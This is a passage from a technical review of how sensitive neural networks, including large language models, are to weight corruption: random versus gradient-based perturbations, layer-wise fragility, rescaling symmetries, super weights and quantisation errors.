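| Parser, attachment score | 87.3 | – | 80.6 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| LSTM, log perplexity (lower is better) | 4.25 | – | – | – | 4.52 |

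The ImageNet gradient came from the same validation images used for scoring, so the CIFAR-10 result is cleaner. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 94.3% to 36.1%.

The Transformer lost less than two BLEU points at a budget of 0.001. At 0.01, the gradient-based corruption destroyed its translations, while random noise lowered its score by half a point. The LSTM was the least sensitive. At 0.1, random noise raised its log perplexity only to 4.43, but the gradient-based corruption raised it to 13.25, which is worse than the 9.21 expected from guessing uniformly among the model's 10,000 words. At the same budget, both kinds of corruption reduced the other four networks to chance or to a score of zero. The networks' ranking by sensitivity depends partly on how large their weights are.

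In these tests, random noise needed a budget roughly ten times larger to do similar damage. On ImageNet, random changes of 0.01 cut accuracy to 30.3%, and gradient-based changes of 0.001 cut it to 22.2%. This gap is far smaller than a factor of thousands, and curvature probably accounts for much of the difference. When every weight moves by ε, each squared change equals ε² instead of averaging ε²/k, so the average curvature term is ½ε² tr(H), which is not divided by k. Random changes of 0.01 across 25 million weights have an L2 length of 50. At that distance, the slope at the starting point predicts the loss poorly, and the factor of √k no longer applies.

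The gap is wider when only 100 weights may change, because the gradient then also determines which weights to corrupt. With 100 changes of size 1, random corruption left the ImageNet classifier intact, while gradient-based corruption cut its accuracy to 0.1%. The Transformer scored 35.25 and the parser 87.1 after random corruption, and both scored zero after gradient-based corruption.

Neither corruption affected the CIFAR-10 classifier or the LSTM at that size. Changes of 10 did affect the CIFAR-10 classifier, leaving it with 77.1% accuracy after random corruption and 44.8% after gradient-based corruption. The LSTM tolerated changes of 10 but broke down at 100, where even random corruption raised its log perplexity to 16.90. One hundred weights are a tiny fraction of each network, but changes of 10 or 100 are far larger than typical trained weights.

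### Noise of a fixed size per weight

Because random noise is nearly at right angles to the gradient, it becomes harmless in large models if its total length stays fixed. Researchers who study large models usually fix the standard deviation σ of the noise on each weight instead. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) point out in *Recoverable but Not Stationary* that the total length then grows as √k, which exactly cancels the shrinking overlap with the gradient. The typical slope term is therefore σG, regardless of the number of weights.

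A linear approximation of the loss helps explain why random search can find improvements to a language model with a billion weights. If a researcher tries N random changes, each adding noise of standard deviation σ to k weights, and keeps the best, the expected gain is about σG√(2 ln N), where G is the length of the gradient. This holds as long as the loss is nearly linear. The same formula gives the expected harm of the worst of the N changes. The true worst case for a change of the same total length is σ√k·G, which is √k times the effect of a typical random change. For half a billion weights, that factor is about 22,000.

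One experiment tested where the linear approximation holds by applying random changes and their exact opposites to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. Half the difference between the two resulting losses isolates the slope term. Their average, minus the original loss, isolates the curvature term. The slope term dominated at a scale of around σ = 0.0001. Above that scale, the curvature term dominated and random changes became destructive. The pattern varied by task. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, downward curvature dominated at every scale tested.

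### Basins and cliffs in language models

Chen and colleagues moved the weights of three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B) along random directions and rescored the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. The safety test, AdvBench, is a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Scores stayed nearly level up to some distance and then collapsed, a shape that Chen and colleagues call a basin.

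In Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score held at 0.84 and the general-knowledge score at 0.76 until the noise scale on each weight reached 0.0015. Programming was more fragile, with its score falling from 0.88 to 0.80 at a noise scale of 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Models that also process images have these stable regions (basins) too, and they are widest for basic tasks such as reading text in a picture.

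The basins grow with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, and its performance declined smoothly. The largest, with 32 billion, had a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's, measured in noise per weight. Measured in total L2 length, it was about four times as wide, because the same noise per weight adds up over more weights.

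For the worst direction, Chen and colleagues used a multi-step gradient search and gave the corruption the same L2 length as the random noise. Every score in every model had collapsed by the smallest step they plotted, so the sharp drop must occur closer to the trained weights than that step, but the plot does not show where. Matching the lengths also lets the search make a very large change in a model this size. Noise of 0.001 per weight has a length of about 84 across 7 billion weights, whereas fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, moved its weights by at most 3.14.

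Fine-tuning directions fall between the worst case and random noise. Moving Qwen2.5-7B towards its official long-context version was about as harmless as moving it in a random direction. The basin was narrower in the direction of the Alpaca fine-tuning. In the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful requests, safety collapsed rapidly but the other scores stayed intact.

A single random direction might be unrepresentative, so Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench and counted how often the noise caused no loss of safety. They concluded with 99% confidence that this holds for over 90% of directions at a noise scale of 0.01, and for over 65% at 0.02. Safety could still drop sharply in the most harmful directions, because they make up a vanishingly small share of the total.

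The noise scale in that result is hard to reconcile with the same model's raw scores elsewhere in the paper, where safety stays perfect only up to 0.001 and programming has fallen to zero by 0.006. The finding that most directions are safe is more reliable than the exact distance over which they stay safe.

### Why the basin floor is flat

The flat floor appears when each answer is scored as either right or wrong. The model's word probabilities change smoothly under noise, but its answer changes only when a different word becomes the most likely. Chen and colleagues say this is why an earlier study by Peng and colleagues, which measured likelihood, found a gradual decline instead of a basin.

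Their own measurements on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights show the smooth change. The model's loss was 3.05 without noise, 3.07 at a noise scale of 0.005 and 3.13 at 0.010. Doubling the noise quadrupled the rise in loss, from 0.02 to 0.08, as the curvature term predicts. At larger noise scales the loss rose faster than that, to 3.68 at 0.020 and 6.08 at 0.030.

Chen and colleagues argue that a basin is more than this threshold effect. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, then gave the same prompt to nine copies of the model with noise added to their weights. The copies' replies were worded differently, but all nine refused. Each copy always output the most likely next word, so the differences came from the noise in the weights. This supports their argument, although it is a single request on a subject where a refusal is easy to recognise.

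A wide basin can also limit the worst case, provided that the operator deliberately runs the model with fresh random noise on its weights. Chen and colleagues borrow this result from randomised smoothing, a method for proving that classifiers resist altered inputs. If the noisy model has an average score of p, on a scale from 0 to 1, then after any further change of L2 length d its average score is at least

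Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding noise blurs the cliff, because shifting the weights by much less than σ hardly alters the range of noisy models that the operator might draw.

The protected region is tiny. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the average score stays above one half for any change shorter than about 0.0038. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise has a typical length of 251, about 66,000 times that limit. Every fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured moved the weights further than their guarantee covers.

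### Does longer training make a model more sensitive?

Bigger models tolerate more noise per weight, but longer training may make them less tolerant. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small language models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They added random noise in proportion to the spread of the weights' initial values. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models trained on more tokens.

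With more training, the intact models kept improving but also became more sensitive to noise. The perplexity of the noisy models therefore fell at first, then rose once the added sensitivity outweighed the improvement. With stronger noise, it began rising earlier.

These were extreme amounts of training. For the model with 30 million weights, 128 billion tokens is over 4,000 per weight, more than twice the ratio for Llama-3-8B. Springer and colleagues also found a related effect in OLMo-1B, an openly published model with a billion weights. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They did not find the effect in the 7-billion-weight OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model had been trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about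 2,500 when the smaller model began to do worse.

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend, with the basin of their GPT-2 model widening throughout pretraining. Basins may widen early in training and narrow much later, but neither experiment covers the whole range. The GPT-2 model was trained on roughly 160 tokens per weight, while the shortest training length Springer and colleagues tested for their 30-million-weight model was already about 130 tokens per weight.

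In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the growing sensitivity to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and usually falls towards the end of training. They added random noise to successive checkpoints of five language models and measured how far the predictions shifted. Sensitivity rose during pretraining. In the two models trained at a constant learning rate for most of their training, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, it stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then jumped.

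Rofin and colleagues base their explanation on plain gradient descent, which becomes unstable where the sharpest curvature exceeds 2/η, with η the learning rate. A large learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of the most sharply curved regions, which they can enter at a smaller one. The researchers acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that this rule holds for language models, which are trained with more complicated methods, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

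The flat stretch in the two constant-rate models is good evidence that more tokens alone need not raise sensitivity. It does not fully explain the results of Springer and colleagues, who lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models and still found that those trained longer were more sensitive. A longer schedule also includes more steps at low learning rates, which might account for the difference. Testing this would require training models for different lengths of time at a constant rate, then applying an identical decay to each.

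Fine-tuning experiments give some support to the idea that longer pretraining can make language models more fragile. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) compared checkpoints of the language model BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and found that longer pretraining could make fine-tuning less stable under small perturbations. It found the same in models that generate text, but small image models became more stable.

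Changing the training method can reduce sensitivity without changing the amount of data. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares two versions of a billion-weight model. For one version, a late stage of pretraining used a method that favours flatter regions of the loss. The two versions had almost equal average benchmark scores, 42.9 for the flatter one and 43.2 for the ordinary one. Rounding the weights to 4 bits caused a 40% smaller drop in performance in the flatter version.

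## Which layers are most fragile, and is the comparison fair?

Sun and colleagues also corrupted one part of each network at a time to find where a given change does the most harm. Normalisation layers were the most fragile, and embedding and attention layers were the least, but the ranking depends heavily on the corruption budget.

### Five kinds of layer

A convolution layer slides small filters across an image, using the same weights at every position. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of incoming and outgoing signals. An embedding layer is a table with one list of numbers, called a word vector, for each word or piece of a word. An attention layer calculates how relevant each word in a text is to the others and mixes their signals accordingly. A normalisation layer brings its incoming signals to a standard level and spread, then rescales and shifts them by trained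 amounts.

Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, write the last of these operations as

output = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the signals, and the scale γ and shift β are trained weights. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in image classifiers such as ResNet-34, computes μ and σ over a batch of examples during training and uses stored estimates after training. Layer normalisation, the usual kind in Transformers, always computes them separately for each word from that word's signals.

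### Corrupting one part at a time

The probe takes four steps:

1. Choose a group of weights, such as all the attention weights or all the weights in one layer.
2. Compute the gradient for that group and build the one-step corruption within the budget.
3. Add the corruption to the group and leave every other weight alone.
4. Measure the fall in the network's score, restore the weights and move on to the next group.

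Sun and colleagues let the corruption change 10 weights in each group when comparing types of layer, and 100 when comparing positions in the network. They used L∞ budgets of 10 for ResNet-34 and 0.2 for the German-to-English Transformer.

Normalisation layers were the most sensitive part of both networks. Convolutions were more sensitive than fully connected layers, and embeddings and attention were relatively robust. In a more detailed probe of ResNet-34, with budgets of 0.5 on ImageNet and 5 on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation was again usually more fragile than the components around it.

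Sun and colleagues offer conjectures to explain these differences but did not test them separately. They suggest that a slight change to a normalisation layer's scale or shift could disrupt the signals throughout the network. They also suggest that convolutions are sensitive because each filter weight acts at many positions, whereas a fully connected weight acts only once. They call the robustness of attention "intriguing" but do not explain it.

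A convolution uses each weight at many positions, so the weight's gradient entry is the sum of its effects at all of them. In the standard ResNet-34, a filter in the first group of layers acts at 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions in an ImageNet picture, and a filter in the last group acts at 49. If the effects mostly add up, early filters should have larger gradient entries than late ones, but the number of positions matters less if the effects mostly cancel.

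The small budget explains the result for embeddings. Ten changed weights can alter at most ten word vectors, and the German–English model of Zhang and colleagues has a vocabulary of 10,149 entries. Most sentences would contain few of the damaged words, unless the corruption hit very common ones.

Convolutions and fully connected layers are also hard to compare because only one of the two networks, ResNet-34, has convolutions, and its standard version has just one fully connected layer, at the end. That layer could appear sturdy because of its position rather than its type.

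### Early and late layers

Sun and colleagues write in their main text that the lower layers of ResNet-34, those nearest the input, are less robust than the upper ones, but they write the opposite in two figure captions in the appendix. The scores in the appendix help settle which is right. The table shows accuracy after a one-step corruption of 100 weights in one of the network's four groups of layers, under an L2 budget. A dash marks a score within 0.1 of the intact network's.

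| Dataset (intact accuracy) | L2 budget | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (72.5) | 1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet (72.5) | 2 | 51.6 | 56.9 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet (72.5) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (94.3) | 20 | 93.6 | – | 87.6 | – |
| CIFAR-10 (94.3) | 50 | 62.2 | 29.6 | 31.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 (94.3) | 100 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 92.5 |

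The last group of layers is the least fragile on both datasets, so the main text is more accurate than the captions. But the first group is clearly the most fragile only on ImageNet, at budgets of 1 and 2. On CIFAR-10, the middle groups break first.

Sun and colleagues suggest that early layers matter more because they detect basic visual patterns that later layers depend on. This is also a conjecture, and we would expect a similar trend from the number of positions at which each filter acts.

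The Transformer has a six-layer encoder, which reads the German sentence, and a six-layer decoder, which writes the English one. The next table gives BLEU scores after the same kind of corruption, also of 100 weights. The intact model scores 35.33.

| Part | L2 budget | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 1 | – | – | 9.68 | 33.54 | 35.04 | 1.76 |
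| Encoder | 2 | – | 27.23 | 0.53 | 2.79 | 32.85 | 0.05 |
| Decoder | 1 | 34.99 | 34.71 | 35.17 | 34.53 | 34.37 | 21.90 |
| Decoder | 2 | 33.86 | 33.08 | 32.09 | 31.00 | 32.00 | 1.97 |

The last decoder layer is far more fragile than the other five, which differ little. Sun and colleagues conclude more broadly that upper decoder layers are less robust, perhaps because these layers choose the specific words of the translation. They report no clear trend in the encoder, but its last layer is its weakest and does worse than the last decoder layer at both budgets. The third encoder layer is also unusually weak and breaks long before the fifth. The table gives no spread over repeated training runs, so this weakness may be peculiar to this one model.

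The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues used the multi-step search on two translation models and found that higher layers were more fragile in both the encoder and the decoder. Changing 100 weights in the last decoder layer, each by at most 0.01, cut the English–Vietnamese model's score from 30.64 to 0.98. With a limit of 0.02, the German–English model's score fell from 35.32 to zero. The two papers therefore differ mostly on the encoder, where the earlier paper's scores had already shown a very weak last layer.

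To explain the trend, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that normalisation layers further up correct the disturbance from a corrupted lower layer. A disturbance near the output passes through fewer of these layers.

The two kinds of normalisation might explain why late layers are fragile in Transformers but sturdier in ResNet-34. Layer normalisation recomputes μ and σ from the disturbed signals, so it can undo a change in their overall level or spread. Batch normalisation in a finished network uses stored values, so such a change passes to later layers. Neither paper tested this explanation, for example by swapping one kind of normalisation for the other.

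### Budgets larger than the weights

The L∞ budget of 10 for ResNet-34 is far larger than the weights it changes. A common rule for initialising ReLU networks is to draw each weight with a standard deviation of √(2/m), where m is the number of incoming signals. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 incoming signals, so the standard deviation is 0.059, and a change of 10 is about 170 times that. A 3 × 3 filter over 512 channels has 4,608 incoming signals, so the standard deviation is 0.021, and a change of 10 is about 480 times that.

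Training alters the weights, so these starting values are only a rough guide to the trained ones. But random changes of just 0.01 seriously damaged ResNet-34 on ImageNet, which would be surprising if typical weights were near 10.

A control experiment by Sun and colleagues confirms that the budget is too large for the ImageNet classifier. When they randomly added or subtracted 10 from each of 100 randomly chosen weights, accuracy fell to 0.2%. Almost any change of that size ruins the network, so a gradient-based corruption reveals little about which directions are dangerous.

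Large budgets can also hide differences between layers. If 100 weights each change by 10, the L2 length of the corruption is 100. Corrupting any one of the first three groups of the CIFAR-10 classifier by that much reduces accuracy to between 11.8% and 13.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a length of only 5 reduces accuracy to below 3% for each of the same three groups. The smaller budgets in the appendix are therefore a better basis for comparing layers.

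The Transformer's budget of 0.2 is less extreme. A standard Transformer for this task represents each word with 512 numbers, and its weights typically start at around 1/√512, or 0.044, so a change of 0.2 is four or five times the size of a typical starting weight. Changing 100 random weights by 1 hardly affected this model, so its layer ranking depends much more on the direction of the corruption than the ResNet's does.

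Even so, both budgets are far too large for the theory that justifies the one-step method. When an L∞ corruption may change n of a group's k weights, the error term in Theorem 2 is

Lε√(kn)/(2G)

where L is the smoothness constant and G is the length of the gradient. The standard ResNet-34 has about 17,000 normalisation weights and 21 million convolution weights. Suppose for illustration that L equals G in both groups. With ε = 10 and n = 10, the theorem allows the true worst case to be about 2,000 times the one-step result for the normalisation layers and about 73,000 times for the convolutions. The guarantee is useless for both groups, but it is also 35 times looser for the convolutions, so the probe could miss more of their fragility.

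Results on German–English translation show how much damage a one-step probe can miss. With 100 weights free to change anywhere in the network, a one-step corruption of 0.1 per weight left a BLEU score of 31.68. In the follow-up, a multi-step corruption of 0.01 per weight left a score of 1.64. The two models had slightly different training settings, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A layer may therefore look sturdy under the one-step probe only because its loss curves sharply and the initial gradient points to the wrong weights.

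### Unequal numbers of weights

Normalisation weights make up about 0.1% of a typical network, according to Müller and colleagues. In the standard ResNet-34, ten weights are 0.06% of the normalisation weights but only 0.00005% of the convolution weights. Although the budget changes the same number of weights in each group, the share it changes is more than a thousand times as large for the normalisation weights.

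The position results have the same problem. The first group of layers in the standard ResNet-34 contains about 0.2 million convolution weights and the last group about 13 million, so 100 weights make up a share of the first group roughly 60 times larger than their share of the last. The layers within a Transformer's encoder or decoder all have the same number of weights, which makes comparisons among them fairer.

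A larger group does have one disadvantage under a fixed count, because the corruption changes the weights with the largest gradient entries and a larger group contains more candidates. Which effect is stronger depends on how the gradient is spread across the weights.

Suppose layer A has 100 weights, each with a gradient entry of 1, and layer B has 10,000 weights, each with an entry of 0.1. The predicted rises in loss under three budgets are as follows.

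| Budget | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 0.01, ten weights | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| L∞ of 0.01, all weights | 1 | 10 |
| L2 of 0.01, all weights | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Layer A is ten times as fragile as layer B under the first budget, layer B is ten times as fragile as layer A under the second, and the two are equally fragile under the third. All three results are correct, because each budget represents a different threat. Damage from a few faulty memory cells resembles the first budget, while coarse rounding of a whole layer is closer to the second.

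The finding that normalisation layers are the most fragile is therefore best read as a comparison of individual weights. Each γ rescales a whole channel, while a filter weight controls only part of one channel's contribution to another. Corrupting normalisation layers might not do the most damage if every weight in each group could change.

### The rescaling problem

Even layers with the same number of weights can be hard to compare, because two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to criticise sharpness measures for whole networks, and the problem is just as serious for rankings of layers.

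ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

Take a network with one weight in each of two layers:

output = w₂ × ReLU(w₁ × x)

Let w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so an input of 1 gives an output of 6. After rescaling, w₁ = 20 and w₂ = 0.3, and the output is still 6. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit the output rises, and a corruption of 0.1 may change one layer.

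| Network | Rise from corrupting layer 1 | Rise from corrupting layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, weights 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rescaled, weights 20 and 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.0 |

In the original network, the first layer is more fragile than the second. In the rescaled network, the second layer is about 67 times as fragile as the first, even though the two networks produce identical outputs.

Dinh and colleagues derive the general rule for rescaling two consecutive layers. Multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α divides the first layer's part of the gradient by α and multiplies the second's by α. The curvature within each layer changes by the square of that factor, so with α = 10 it falls to a hundredth in the first layer and grows a hundredfold in the second.

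Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in such a network therefore has an equivalent version whose sharpest curvature is arbitrarily large. Defining flatness instead as the volume of the connected region of weights where the loss stays nearly the same doesn't solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network in which neither layer is all zeros, so it cannot distinguish one minimum from another. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) still treats rescaling as a fundamental objection to simple Hessian-based measures.

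Normalisation layers can be rescaled in the same way. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that in a common ResNet design, where a ReLU and a convolution follow each batch normalisation, one can multiply γ and β by any positive number and divide the convolution weights by it without changing the classifier's predictions. With a factor of 10, the gradient entries of the normalisation layer shrink tenfold and those of the convolution grow tenfold, so their relative fragility under a fixed small budget changes by a factor of 100.

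Transformer weights can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. In an attention layer, the relevance scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so enlarging one and shrinking the other by the same factor has no effect. The same rescaling is possible between a layer normalisation and the fully connected layer after it.

The original ranking is still useful for a device that disturbs every stored number by the same absolute amount, because the scale of the stored weights then matters. Rescaling could protect such a network by shifting sensitivity from one layer to another. But the ranking is not evidence that normalisation is inherently more fragile than convolution, because it depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

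### Adaptive sharpness

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in *ASAM* (2021), removes this dependence by measuring each change relative to the weight it alters. In its worst-case form it is

max over a with ‖a/|w|‖ₚ ≤ ρ of [L(w + a) − L(w)]

The division is entry by entry, and ρ (rho) is the budget. Under an L∞ norm, each weight may change by at most a fraction ρ of its own size, so ρ = 0.05 allows changes of up to 5%.

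In the network with weights 2 and 3, a 5% budget lets the first weight move by 0.1 or the second by 0.15. Either change raises the loss by 0.3. In the rescaled network, the first weight can move by 1 or the second by 0.015. Either change again raises the loss by 0.3, so the two layers are equally fragile before and after rescaling.

The proof for larger networks follows the same reasoning. If rescaling multiplies a weight by 10, it also multiplies the allowed change by 10. Every corrupted version of the original network then has a rescaled counterpart that computes the same function and fits the same relative budget, so the worst loss is the same for both networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this covers the main rescalings in ResNets and in Transformers that process images. The equality is only approximate for one of these, the rescaling between two fully connected layers separated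 by a smooth variant of ReLU.

The relative budget also affects which weights change most. Under an L2 norm, the one-step solution moves each weight in proportion to w²g, where w is the weight's value and g is its gradient entry. If a normalisation scale of 1 and a filter weight of 0.03 have the same gradient entry, the scale moves about 1,100 times as far.

A purely relative budget is a problem for weights near zero, because it hardly lets them move. The version that Müller and colleagues describe adds a small constant, usually 0.01, to the size of each weight and gives biases a fixed scale of 1. These adjustments make the measure only partly independent of scale. They could also affect where normalisation layers rank, because the shifts β in those layers usually start at zero and may stay small.

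Adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for the scale of a classifier's final scores either. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up those scores lowers both the loss and the measured sharpness without changing any prediction. Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for this by dividing each input's scores by their spread.

None of these studies has ranked layers using a relative budget. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used absolute budgets, and Andriushchenko and colleagues measured whole networks rather than individual layers. The nearest evidence comes from training image classifiers to resist corruption. Müller and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they used an L2 relative budget but left the normalisation weights uncorrupted. Leaving those weights uncorrupted made little difference with most other budgets. Müller and colleagues hypothesise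 that when all weights can be corrupted, L2 relative corruption falls mainly on the normalisation layers.

That would fit the w²g rule, and it gives some reason to expect normalisation layers to stay near the top of the ranking. But it is about which corruptions help in training, and a layer could matter for training without being the most fragile part of the finished network. A direct retest would corrupt one group at a time, using a multi-step search and relative budgets small enough that random changes do no harm. It would report results both for a fixed share of each group's weights and for all of them.

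### Resetting whole layers

Another way to compare layers is to undo the training of one layer at a time. Zhang, Bengio and Singer did this with a range of popular image classifiers in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019). They either returned a layer to the exact values it had before training (re-initialisation) or gave it new random values (re-randomisation). They left the other layers as trained and measured the network's performance again.

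Resetting a layer to its initial values had a negligible effect for some layers, called ambient, but not for others, called critical. The test can also reset a layer to its values from partway through training, to show when the layer learned what the finished network needs.

How far a layer moves during training is a poor guide to how much resetting it will harm the network. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) recounts that the later layers of common image classifiers tended to change a lot during training, by both L2 and L∞ distance, yet the networks still worked when those layers were reset to an early checkpoint or even to their initial values. Zhang, Bengio and Singer conclude that counting weights or adding up their sizes is too coarse to explain how such networks generalise.

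A reset avoids some of the problems with the gradient-based probe. It needs no choice of ε or n, and the size of the change is set by how far the layer's weights moved during training. The finding that late layers are sturdy is also consistent with the result for the last group of ResNet-34.

However, the two tests measure different things. A reset is a large corruption in one direction, from the trained weights back to the initial ones. A network that still works after a layer is reset might fail after a much smaller change to that layer in the worst direction. Working after a reset mainly shows that the network does not depend on what the layer learned.

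Speech recognition models show similar differences between layers. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) reports ambient layers in models of every size tested, with more of them in larger models. In the largest model, several layers could be reset to new random values with little change in the word error rate. The division into ambient and critical layers became clearer as training went on, so it depends partly on training, not only on a layer's position.

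In the same experiments, batch normalisation made models less tolerant of resetting. This is distinct from the fragility of the normalisation weights themselves, because the damage begins in another layer. The reason may be that the stored means and standard deviations no longer match a reset layer's outputs.

### Single weights in language models

In some language models, removing a single weight can raise perplexity by orders of magnitude. Yu and colleagues called such weights super weights. Removing a weight means setting it to zero, which is a corruption with n = 1 and a size equal to the weight's magnitude, or 100% under a relative budget.

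Yu and colleagues located super weights by running a model once and tracing unusually large internal signals back to the weights that produced them. These weights lie in the last matrix of a feed-forward block, which consists of the two or three fully connected matrices after the attention layer. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested whether the locations depend on the text by running 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recording which weights produced the largest signals. Nine weights did so for every passage, and only 58 weights appeared in total.

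They then set the published super weights of five models to zero, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-1B it rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on the ARC-Easy science questions fell from 60.7% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can still pick the right answer from four fixed options when it can no longer write sensible text, so how fragile a weight appears depends on which score is used.

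Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed weights in five other models and found no measurable effect, which shows that a large weight is not necessarily a critical one. They selected these weights by size alone, without tracing the signal spikes, so they may have missed any super weights these models contain.

A training experiment suggests that even changes meant to improve the model can do serious harm when they are confined to these positions. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in each OLMo model, from 100 to 8,192 of them, and froze the rest. The loss on the training examples fell, but accuracy on new questions dropped to the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised OLMo-1B's accuracy to 64.2%.

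Super weights complicate any ranking by layer type. They are in fully connected layers, which seemed less fragile than convolutions in ResNet-34, yet a single super weight can matter more than thousands of its neighbours. A small-budget probe could also miss them, because it selects weights by the slope of the loss at their current values, which may not predict the effect of setting a large weight to zero.

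## Do real weight errors behave like random or worst-case corruption?

Rounding and analogue noise behave much like random corruption, because nothing aligns them with the gradient. Flipped bits are harder to classify. Most are harmless, but some change a weight so drastically that the network stops working, and an attacker who can choose which bits to flip may need only one or two to break it. The table describes each type of error in terms of the corruption budget.

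| Error | Weights changed | Size of each change | What sets the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Nearly all | At most half a rounding step | Where each weight lies between two grid values |
| Analogue noise | All | Usually small, with no strict limit | Chance, plus any steady drift |
| Accidental bit flip | Usually one | Anything from negligible to astronomical | Chance |
| Deliberate bit flip | One or a few | Anything from negligible to astronomical | The attacker |

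### Rounding to fewer bits

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on a fixed grid. If neighbouring grid values are δ apart, no weight moves by more than δ/2, so rounding is an L∞ corruption with a budget of δ/2. Removing one bit roughly doubles δ. For weights between −0.5 and 0.5, δ/2 is about 0.002 with 8 bits and 0.03 with 4 bits.

Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, used this limit to bound the harm. Ignoring curvature, the one-step formula for an L∞ budget gives

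rise in loss from rounding ≤ (δ/2)‖g‖₁

A gradient with a small L1 norm therefore limits the first-order harm at every bit width. A small L2 norm gives much weaker protection, because the L1 norm of a gradient with k entries can be √k times as large. Alizadeh and colleagues found L1 norms orders of magnitude larger than the L2 norms in a conventionally trained image classifier, and they designed a training method that reduces the L1 norm.

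Suppose a network has weights (0.12, −0.38, 0.57) and gradient (2, −3, 6), and we round the weights to one decimal place, so δ = 0.1. The weights become (0.1, −0.4, 0.6), which changes them by (−0.02, −0.02, 0.03). The slope term is −0.04 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.20, while the bound is 0.05 × 11 = 0.55. The slope term would reach the bound only if every weight lay exactly halfway between two grid values and rounded in the harmful direction.

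Real weights do not line up like this. In a ResNet-18 classifier trained on ImageNet, Alizadeh and colleagues found rounding errors spread evenly between −δ/2 and δ/2. The average square of such an error is δ²/12. If the errors are also unrelated to the gradient, the slope term has a typical size of δ‖g‖₂/√12, which is 0.20 in the example. The bound is larger than this by a factor of

√3 × ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂

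The factor is 2.7 for the three-weight network. For a network with 12 million weights, about the size of ResNet-18, it could reach 6,000 if all the gradient entries had the same size.

Rounding can still destroy a network's accuracy when the steps are coarse. Each bit removed doubles the step δ, so the average curvature term, δ² tr(H)/24, quadruples. When Alizadeh and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of ResNet-18, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.7% to 69.2% at 8 bits, 63.8% at 6 bits and 0.3% at 4 bits.

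Some of that damage came from rounding the signals. Alizadeh and colleagues varied only the weights on CIFAR-10, keeping the signals at 4 bits, and the safe number of bits depended on the network. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, but it lowered a VGG-style classifier's accuracy by 68 points, to near chance.

The slope term still predicts much of the rise in loss caused by errors of 4-bit size. When Alizadeh and colleagues added noise of that size to every weight of ResNet-18, the predicted and actual rises in loss correlated strongly but imperfectly. A worst-case bound that included curvature would be more accurate, but maximising the curvature term under an L∞ budget is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

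### Analogue noise

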